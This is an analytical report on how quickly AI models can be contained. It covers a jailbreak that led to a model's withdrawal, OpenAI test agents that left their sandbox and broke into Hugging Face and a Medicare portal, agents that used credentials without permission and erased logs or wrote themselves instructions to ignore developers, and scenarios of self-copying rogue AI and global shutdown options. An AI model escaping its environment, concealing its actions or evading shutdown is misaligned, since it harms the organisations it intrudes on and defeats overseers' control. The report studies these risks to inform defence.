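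### The new classifier

Anthropic responded with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Fable 5 already had classifiers that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. It calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the margin without reaching the dangerous abilities beyond it, and Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a much more serious kind that would open up a whole range of harmful behaviour.

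Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This figure covers one known technique and does not measure how well the model resists new ones. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the new classifier does little to keep the abilities described in Amazon's report from attackers. It would help by making it harder to use the same route to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

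The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models, checked the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. Both come from parties to the dispute, so CAISI's view of the old safeguards in particular is uncertain.

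### The return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

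Eighteen days passed between the directive and the end of the controls, about 93 times as long as Anthropic took to cut off Willison's access. That time included training the classifier, government testing and approval by several agencies. If Anthropic was right about the severity, withdrawing Fable 5 took a useful product from a very large number of people for nearly three weeks and prevented little harm.

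The cloud platforms also needed time to restore service. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July. Requests to Fable 5 succeeded through one US route but failed through a global route, and the tester could not determine why. A separate interface returned errors in all five regions tested, indicating that the model did not exist.

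### Two faster-moving faults

OpenAI had to correct a different kind of fault in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model excessively flattering. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

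This rollback took about five times as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5, probably in part because OpenAI had to move a very large number of users to another version without interrupting their service, whereas Anthropic could let requests fail and tell customers to choose another model. In the meantime, OpenAI's change to the system prompt partly fixed the problem.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed the replies the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot's replies on X that afternoon. By the company's account, the update was active for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code responsible.

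The table compares the three cases. The times are approximate, because the companies did not always give an hour for each step.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Up to 2.5 days | About 1 day | Less than 5 hours on Anthropic's own service |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Up to 3 days | Less than 1 day | About 24 hours |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Up to 13 hours | At least 3 hours, including execution | Included in the previous figure |

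The comparison is imperfect. Anthropic withdrew a model because of what people might do with it, while OpenAI and xAI corrected behaviour that users could already see. OpenAI and xAI also acted on their own judgement, without a government order.

### How far the cases generalise

A developer that runs a model on its own servers and chooses to comply can end or change access within hours, or within about a day if it has to move users to another version. In the Fable 5 and GPT-4o cases, more time passed before the decision than after it, so an earlier warning or a quicker decision would have helped more than a faster switch.

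Withdrawal was also unusually easy for these three companies. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built essential services around it, and those who had could switch to Opus 4.8. OpenAI had the earlier version of GPT-4o ready. xAI could disable a bot's replies without shutting down the rest of its business. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would probably take longer, because customers would need time to test a replacement.

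The faults were also easier to see than most frauds or intrusions. Users could read Grok's posts and GPT-4o's flattery, and a large investor reported the weakness in Fable 5.

The cases are even weaker evidence about downloaded or stolen weights, which a shutdown like Anthropic's would not have affected. The timeline would also have been different if a developer had ignored the directive, because the government would have had to enforce its order. The events of June did not test how quickly it could do that.

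## How long does harm go unnoticed?

A developer can switch off a model only once someone knows that it should. The detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and its discovery by someone able to stop it. With Fable 5 the lag was at most two and a half days. It was longer in two other cases from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computer systems during internal tests.

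### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. They left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

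| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity by test agents, and staff let the test go on |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems for the first time |
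| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert tells OpenAI of unusual activity inside its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours after the first theft, and its staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. Even if they had stopped every test as soon as the alert came, the time from the first theft to the stop would have been less than 3 per cent shorter.

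Even then, OpenAI did not know that the alert, which concerned later activity inside its own network, was connected to the Hugging Face case. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own response. A few days earlier, on 17 July according to the technical report, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. An earlier timeline, quoted by Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.

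Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself within about two days of the first theft, without knowing where it came from. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sifts security alerts detected the attack. The company could tell that AI agents had carried it out, but not whether they ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Its analysts first tried to study the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the analysts switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

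If Hugging Face had depended on OpenAI to notice, the agents could have kept their access for about eight and a half days, roughly four times as long as they did, though they might have stopped sooner. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and agents were still active inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. Between the alert and when they were stopped, they read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials from OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

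Warning signs began two weeks before the theft. On 27 June staff traced the odd activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and they repaired the system before the tests resumed. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were passing messages to one another. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI stopped the tests 22 days after the first alert.

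These dates come mainly from OpenAI's account. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore does not cover the June alert or the discovery on 19 July.

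### What a test can show about released models

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in the Hugging Face case. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but without the safeguards that apply to customers' requests, so the case was not a failure of a product in public use. The later activity inside OpenAI's network involved another internal model that the company did not intend to release.

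Some of these differences suggest that people would notice a similar fault sooner in a released model. CyberScoop reported that only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype, whereas ChatGPT's users would see many faults for themselves. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning more on its staff's coding work than on research tests. When it later ran its product safeguards on records of the incident, they flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tried. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself.

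The developer has other advantages during a test. It sets the tasks, owns the machines and can read everything the model writes. A customer who wants a model to cause harm will try to disguise the request, and some customers' data never reaches the developer's logs. The case therefore shows that a developer can miss a serious intrusion even with full access to the system responsible, but it gives no estimate of how long the same developer would take to notice misuse by a customer.

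### The Medicare portal

The second case began on 18 June, or 19 June in Australian time, which the intervals below use. An unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had asked to research spending on medicine, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

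| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email of 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | 35.5 hours |
| From the reading to the portal going offline on 15 September | Just over 4 days |

The total is about 88 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email because it starts from the American date.

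OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun searching old records after the Hugging Face intrusion. It then took about a month to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

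The delay did little damage that anyone has found. OpenAI said that the model had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records or kept its access. But the flaw it had used stayed open, so others could have found it too. If the portal had held medical records, Services Australia would have had to investigate nearly three months of possible theft.

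Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach at the agency "might not have been discovered" without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It was searching about 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the review covered tests going back to November 2025.

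OpenAI took ten days to discover that a model had used someone else's access key without permission, and 22 days to discover that another had written itself instructions to ignore its developers, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In October 2026, Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had taken months to discover or disclose two newly disclosed incidents it rated "critical".

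### Is detection the bottleneck?

These cases support doubts about containment that would remain even if every developer could switch off a model in a second. In the cases with public timelines, noticing the harm took between half a day and almost two months, while execution took hours or about a day. A faster switch would therefore shorten only one of the smaller parts of *T*, the time to containment, and would have no effect on harm that nobody notices.

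Deliberate misuse is especially hard to notice because a criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to report it. The victim may see the attack without knowing that AI played a part or which company's model was used, and so be unable to alert whoever can switch the model off. Hugging Face detected its intruders quickly, but for another week it could not have told any developer to switch off a model.

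The argument is less convincing if "detection" means only that someone received a signal. OpenAI received a signal on 27 June and its staff investigated, but they failed to see how serious it was, and no rule required them to stop the test while they were unsure. Training staff to interpret alerts and allowing them to stop a test on incomplete evidence might have solved that problem, but more sensors would not have.

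*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an everyday version of the same failure. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Some of them had seen that he was in trouble, and two had tried to pull him free.

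### What happened in 1,213 reported incidents

Perez, a law professor, also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by a non-profit. He took 1,480 incidents, dating from 2003 onwards, from its May 2026 version and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions for each of the other 1,400 incidents without seeing each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements with rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and judged the hard cases himself.

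Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. He did not count an apology, a lawsuit, a later repair or the withdrawal of a system after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the case as having no stop.

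In the other 241 incidents, something stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34 cases, and automatic cut-offs worked in only 32.

Perez found that stopping the system had been possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The other 632 lacked something needed for a stop, either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126). Authority was missing, for example, in the case of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had a procedure for suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue.

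The pattern reversed for the systems most like OpenAI's agents. Among agentic systems without a feasible stop in place, technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. For physical harms, the figure was about 80 per cent. Only six of those 30 agentic cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence of how easily an AI company could stop a misbehaving model on its own servers.

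The study suggests that detection is not always the main obstacle. COMPAS stayed in use for years after courts and journalists knew about it, so noticing a harm may not be enough to stop it. In other incidents, such as a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, the harm was over before anyone could respond. Perez did not record how long each harm went unnoticed, so his figure of 80 per cent combines harms that people knew about and tolerated with harms they discovered too late.

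### The weaknesses of incident databases

An incident enters a database only after someone has noticed it, linked it to AI and reported it, so undetected harms are missing. Perez points out that faults a company catches early are also likely to be missing, since the company has little reason to publicise them. He expects visible harms such as deepfakes to appear more often than hidden ones. The number of unreported incidents is unknown, so nobody can work out from the database what share of all harmful AI systems get stopped.

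Databases also make detection lags look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all harms come to light after a week and the other half after two years. A database that has existed for one year will contain only the first half, so the average lag in it will be a week, when the true average is about a year. The Medicare breach is a real example. It happened in June 2026, but a list of known incidents compiled in July would have left it out.

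Perez's coding also adds uncertainty. The two models he used agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez resolved their disagreements and also checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or had high stakes. He corrected five of these. Both models can make the same mistake, and the reports they read do not always describe events fully.

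The finding about legal authority depends heavily on Perez's rule that harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, lack a legal remedy. He applied this rule even though reliable screening before publication is not technically feasible, and he acknowledges that a reader who gave more weight to that obstacle would move many of these cases into the technical group. How often the models agreed on this distinction is also unknown, because Perez recorded it only after resolving their answers.

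The finding that most reported harms continued without being stopped is more robust. Perez says it holds when he counts only incidents on which the models agreed, and resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share to about 86 per cent. But it covers only reported harms, many of them from deepfakes and biased software, and only about a tenth of the incidents involved agentic systems.

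### Can monitoring shorten the lag?

Supporters of containment can reply that detection lags can be shortened. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught its intruders over a weekend, and the company says serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its tests. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

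Hugging Face's success is better evidence than OpenAI's claim, because its system caught an attack that nobody had described in advance. OpenAI's claim concerns an incident the company had already studied in detail, and the company did not report how often the new system raises false alarms. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the test continue.

Agents may also try to hide what they are doing. OpenAI found that some models involved in the Hugging Face incident had tried to erase or alter records of their actions, and that they discussed these attempts openly in their written reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning could have caught them, but this works only as long as models keep writing down such plans. Mediafax reported that OpenAI had found instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 per cent of the work summaries it monitored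 during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The lower figure is encouraging if the monitors were equally good at spotting concealment in both models.

In September, OpenAI said that the AI industry had not solved alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

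Searching old records can uncover harms that live monitoring missed, as it did in the Medicare case, but only while the records exist. OpenAI still had its June test records in August. But if a customer had used a released model to break into the same portal on the same day, OpenAI would by default have deleted the logs after 30 days, more than three weeks before 12 August.

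## What keeps running after a withdrawal?

Even if a developer notices a harm in time and cuts off its hosted model everywhere, some of the harm may continue. People may have downloaded the weights, or a thief may have copied them. Users may switch to another model that can do the same things. In future, a system might also copy itself to computers its developer does not control. Each of these raises *q*, the share of the harm that survives containment. If the surviving harm grows, it can undo most of the benefit of a fast response.

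### Downloaded weights

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that Microsoft deleted it a few hours later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites Microsoft had removed it from. The team apologised on 16 April, saying it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new procedure, according to the technology site Android Authority.

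OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, also had a copy of WizardLM-2 and launched it on its own service at almost the moment Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone checking for the withdrawn model by name could have missed it. The name referred to Mixtral 8x22B, the open model from the French company Mistral that Microsoft had trained further to make WizardLM-2. Microsoft could delete only its own version, so Mistral's original stayed available, and that same week Mistral released its own version trained to follow instructions.

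Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missed test, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly copies spread, but it provides little evidence of how much harm they do.

In a larger case, the model-sharing website Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban image models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Its payment processors had pressed it to act, and 404 Media had found that people used the site's models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files. Its users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

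Copies survived both on Civitai, where users had warning of the removal, and after the withdrawal of WizardLM-2, where they had none. A surprise removal probably leaves fewer copies, but a few hours online can be enough for people to copy a model. A similar case may have occurred in July 2026. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, published on an anonymous website, reports that users shared alternative download links after Microsoft took down a family of image models. That account needs confirmation.

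Asking people to delete their copies would not solve the problem, because one remaining copy can supply everyone else. Suppose 500 people have downloaded a model and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of deleting it on request. The chance that all 500 delete it is less than 1 per cent.

Removing a model from the main websites can still reduce harm by making the model harder to find and use. How much depends on who causes the harm. If removal put off nine casual users in ten but only one skilled, determined attacker in ten, it would prevent most of a harm that casual users cause, such as fake sexual images of classmates, but very little of a harm that a few skilled attackers cause. The websites would also have to keep looking for new uploads. They can block exact copies by comparing files, but this misses copies with slightly altered weights.

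### Stolen weights

Stealing a model may not take long. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would take roughly two and a quarter hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Closed models may be larger, but their developers rarely publish their size.

A stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the service its developer withdrew. A thief who ran the weights elsewhere could leave out separate safeguards, such as the classifiers used with Fable 5. Suspending the public service would then cut off customers but leave the thief with an unguarded copy. Unlike the people who archived Civitai's models, the thief would have good reason to keep the copy secret.

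Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread if the weights have reached only a small group. They would still find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

### Why deletion is so hard to prove

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is mainly concerned with what governments can verify about each other. He argues that deleting a "catastrophically dangerous" model would not be enough. By this he means a model that could cause large-scale harm, greatly help to develop another model that could, or do either after modification.

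1. Training a frontier model already creates many copies. Developers run numerous instances of the weights on different chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, along the way.
2. Anyone who wants to prove deletion must therefore show that no copy remains anywhere. Tamper-proof logs could record the copies that the developer made openly, but they might miss weights that someone extracted through a side channel, such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.
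3. The developer has the easiest access to the hardware and may want to keep a copy. An honest developer has no way to show that it did not.
4. Other governments would therefore have to assume that the model might still exist, and would need continued monitoring to be confident that nobody was using it.

This monitoring would be far harder than monitoring training, because a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train. If a hidden copy ran on eight chips, inspectors would be looking for a cluster 1,250 to 12,500 times smaller than the one used for training. Barnett adds that monitoring might begin too late, after someone had taken the weights out.

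The argument is strong if the standard is proof that no copy exists, because copying is easy and nobody has a method for proving this. That standard is demanding, though. A company that deletes every copy it knows of may have ended the danger, even if it cannot convince a rival government. An arms-control treaty depends on convincing that government, but people harmed by the model care whether the danger has ended. Barnett's proposed limits on training would let people keep running the models that existed when he wrote, because he did not regard those as catastrophically dangerous. His argument therefore concerns models more dangerous than the ones developers have withdrawn so far.

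### Substitute models

A withdrawal also achieves little if attackers can use something equally capable. Anthropic's tests, for example, suggested that weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. When no equal exists, withdrawing a model delays attackers until one appears. Let *L* be the time by which freely downloadable models trail the withdrawn model at its release, and *a* the time it had been on sale when the developer withdrew it. The withdrawal then buys a period of

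*L* − *a*,

or nothing if *a* is larger than *L*.

If open-weight models trail hosted ones by six months, a developer that withdraws a model after three days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, keeps its special abilities from most attackers for almost six months. Withdrawing it after four months keeps them away for only two. If a competitor already sells an equally capable hosted model, the withdrawal can prevent harm only if the competitor acts too. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, nobody can withdraw those abilities.

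*L* depends partly on how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Barnett cites estimates that it falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If it falls *r*-fold a year, a developer with 1/*k* of the computing power used to train the original model can match that model after log *k* / log *r* years. The table applies this formula to both ends of the range.

| The follower's computing power | Delay if costs fall 3-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 60-fold a year |
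|---|---|---|
| A third of the original | 12 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 50 months | 13 months |

These delays are a rough guide, since the formula assumes the follower knows the latest methods and never buys more chips. Followers usually buy more, and they can also train on a leading model's answers, so the true delay may be shorter. It may be longer if the leading companies keep their best methods secret. Barnett also warns that a model can become more capable by using more computing power on each answer, which would let a follower close part of the gap without training a better model.

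A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know how far substitutes trail in the particular dangerous ability, because an average lag across many tests could mislead it. For example, an open model might be a year behind the leading model at long hacking operations but level with it at writing fraudulent emails. Withdrawing the leading model would then delay the hacking but not the fraudulent emails.

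The delay is most useful if defenders can use the time. A six-month lag would easily cover the few weeks that a US official thought the government might need to prepare its systems for Mythos 5. Software companies could use the same months to repair flaws that the model had found. If nobody uses the time, a steady harm of 100 units a month would start six months later. The withdrawal would still have prevented 600 units of harm, but the monthly rate after that would be the same as if the developer had never acted.

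### Systems that copy themselves

Downloaded, stolen and substitute models all need people to run them. Barnett also considers future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. It would not always be catastrophic, because a system might spread widely but be unable to do large-scale harm.

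The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had some of the skills a system would need to move its weights elsewhere, but they stopped when OpenAI's staff stopped the tests. A system that had already moved its weights would have kept running.

The difficulty of a response would depend on where the copies were. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett and two colleagues, suggests tracing a rogue system through its internet address. If it ran only in a few data centres, shutting it down would be fairly simple. If it had spread to personal computers, the researchers were unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They propose slowing the spread by making it harder for the system to get resources. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance websites could check more strictly that customers were real people, and governments could ask the public not to help the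 system.

Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". He argues that an emergency plan helps only when people can still regain control. For cases where they could not, he recommends changing the world beforehand so that regaining control would be possible, even if extremely costly. For example, robots' hardware could require regular authorisation from a human-controlled system, and power stations could have a physical shutdown mechanism that no hacker could bypass.

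He divides the costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to control it. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape, but many AI systems might interact faster than people can follow, or a society might become too dependent on AI to switch it off.

Adversarial cases vary with the system's ability and with how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure. Gruetzemacher describes four:

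- A **nuisance rogue** resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to pose a serious challenge.
- A **self-exfiltration window** is the short period after a very capable system has escaped but before it has built up backups, when it still depends on machines that responders can identify.
- A **swarm** consists of many less capable copies on cloud servers and consumer devices, which are hard to remove because they are everywhere.
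- A **rogue AI**, in his narrow sense, is both highly capable and deeply embedded, and may have prepared for attempts to contain it.

Speed matters most in the self-exfiltration window, because a late response could face the much harder problem of a rogue AI.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher matches these cases to measures of increasing severity.

| Class | Extent of the restrictions | Measures against a hostile system | Measures against an accident |
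|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected machines, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, limits on automated decisions, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a joint international response | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, splitting national networks |
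| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

A developer that stops a misbehaving system on its own servers would normally be using Class 0 measures. For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt US share trading when prices fall steeply. They should be quick to reset, and the system should disconnect if they fail. Against a hostile system, he wants officials to authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

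Lifting the restrictions could be dangerous if dormant clones remain, as Gruetzemacher fears. He imagines a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. The program restarts the system when reports suggest that the authorities have relaxed. The surest remedy is to leave the networks disconnected or replace the infrastructure. He considers this unlikely unless the damage has come close to threatening human survival.

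Class 1 restrictions that last for days could break supply chains, and a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher's rule is that a measure should be used only when the damage from the incident is of about the same order as the damage from the measure itself.

This rule needs an adjustment for uncertainty. Let *P* be the chance that the alarm is real, *E* the chance that the measure works, *H* the further harm it would prevent if it did, and *C* its cost. On average, acting is worthwhile only if

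*P* × *E* × *H* > *C*.

If the alarm has a 50% chance of being real and the measure has a 50% chance of working, the harm at stake must be more than four times the cost, *C*, to justify acting. A society that could feed people and run hospitals during a shutdown would have a lower *C*, so it could justify acting sooner. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing to do this, partly for that reason.

Nobody has tried his proposed framework in a real emergency. It leaves out detection and verification, although choosing between a circuit breaker and gradual escalation depends on recognising whether a system is hostile. He also acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that he has not worked out the international coordination that a widely spread system would require.

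### Could a government shut down the world's computers?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND researcher Vermeer (2025) examines three of the most extreme measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against a hostile AI system that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He sets aside local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, though he expects them to be an important part of any strategy. All three global options have serious problems.

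**Electromagnetic pulses.** A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces a pulse that can destroy electronics below it. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometres with a pulse of at least three-quarters of the maximum strength. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They could not all happen at once because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

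Even then, the pulses might not disable their main target. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are well shielded. The pulses could wreck the power grid that people need and still leave some of the AI's computers working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that anyone could meet all the conditions under which the option would make sense.

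Shutting down the internet might stop the system from spreading and coordinating its copies, and Vermeer describes several ways to attempt it. The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to one another, but many of them are probably outside the United States. Disabling the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be easier for the US government because American organisations run most of them. But stored copies of the records would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

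Cutting physical connections would be more robust but far slower. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, although private networks and satellites would still carry some. Any shutdown would also hamper banks, emergency services and the people hunting the AI, and it would not remove the AI from the machines it was already on.

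**Other AI systems.** Vermeer discusses programs that would copy themselves across the internet and use up the computing power the hostile system needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete that system. The hunter/killer AI could run on whole data centres, while the hostile system might have only the computing power it could steal. But an AI with enough freedom to win might itself escape control, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it lose. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative.

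He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a hostile system that has spread worldwide, so prevention is of the highest importance. This conclusion concerns the worst case, and he calls the analysis preliminary. He also argues that countries that had planned together could respond locally and nationally with less collateral damage.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is somewhat more hopeful about networks. He points out that responders could disrupt a system without shutting down the whole internet, though he expects the system to keep spreading to some extent. He would use hunter/killer programs mainly after containment, because they cannot cut off what a system needs as quickly as a power or network shutdown can.

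### Apollo Research's playbook

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has concentrated on limiting what a system can do before anyone loses control of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of severity. A "deviation" does some harm but falls short of a national emergency, for which the paper uses a threshold of about $1.4 billion in losses. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

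A case's place on this scale depends on its severity and persistence. Persistence covers both how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions by the AI and how hard it is to interrupt a process it has already started. Withdrawing a model might prevent further actions without stopping such a process, as when the model has written code that spreads without it.

The researchers' evidence consists of imagined events. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. The researchers used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot identify harms that are small but very hard to stop, such as those that surviving copies of a moderately dangerous open model could cause.

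The playbook advises organisations to control three things:

- **Deployment context:** where they use a system and for what, with special care in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure.
- **Affordances:** the tools and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access.
- **Permissions:** what they authorise it to do with those tools, which should be no more than the task requires.

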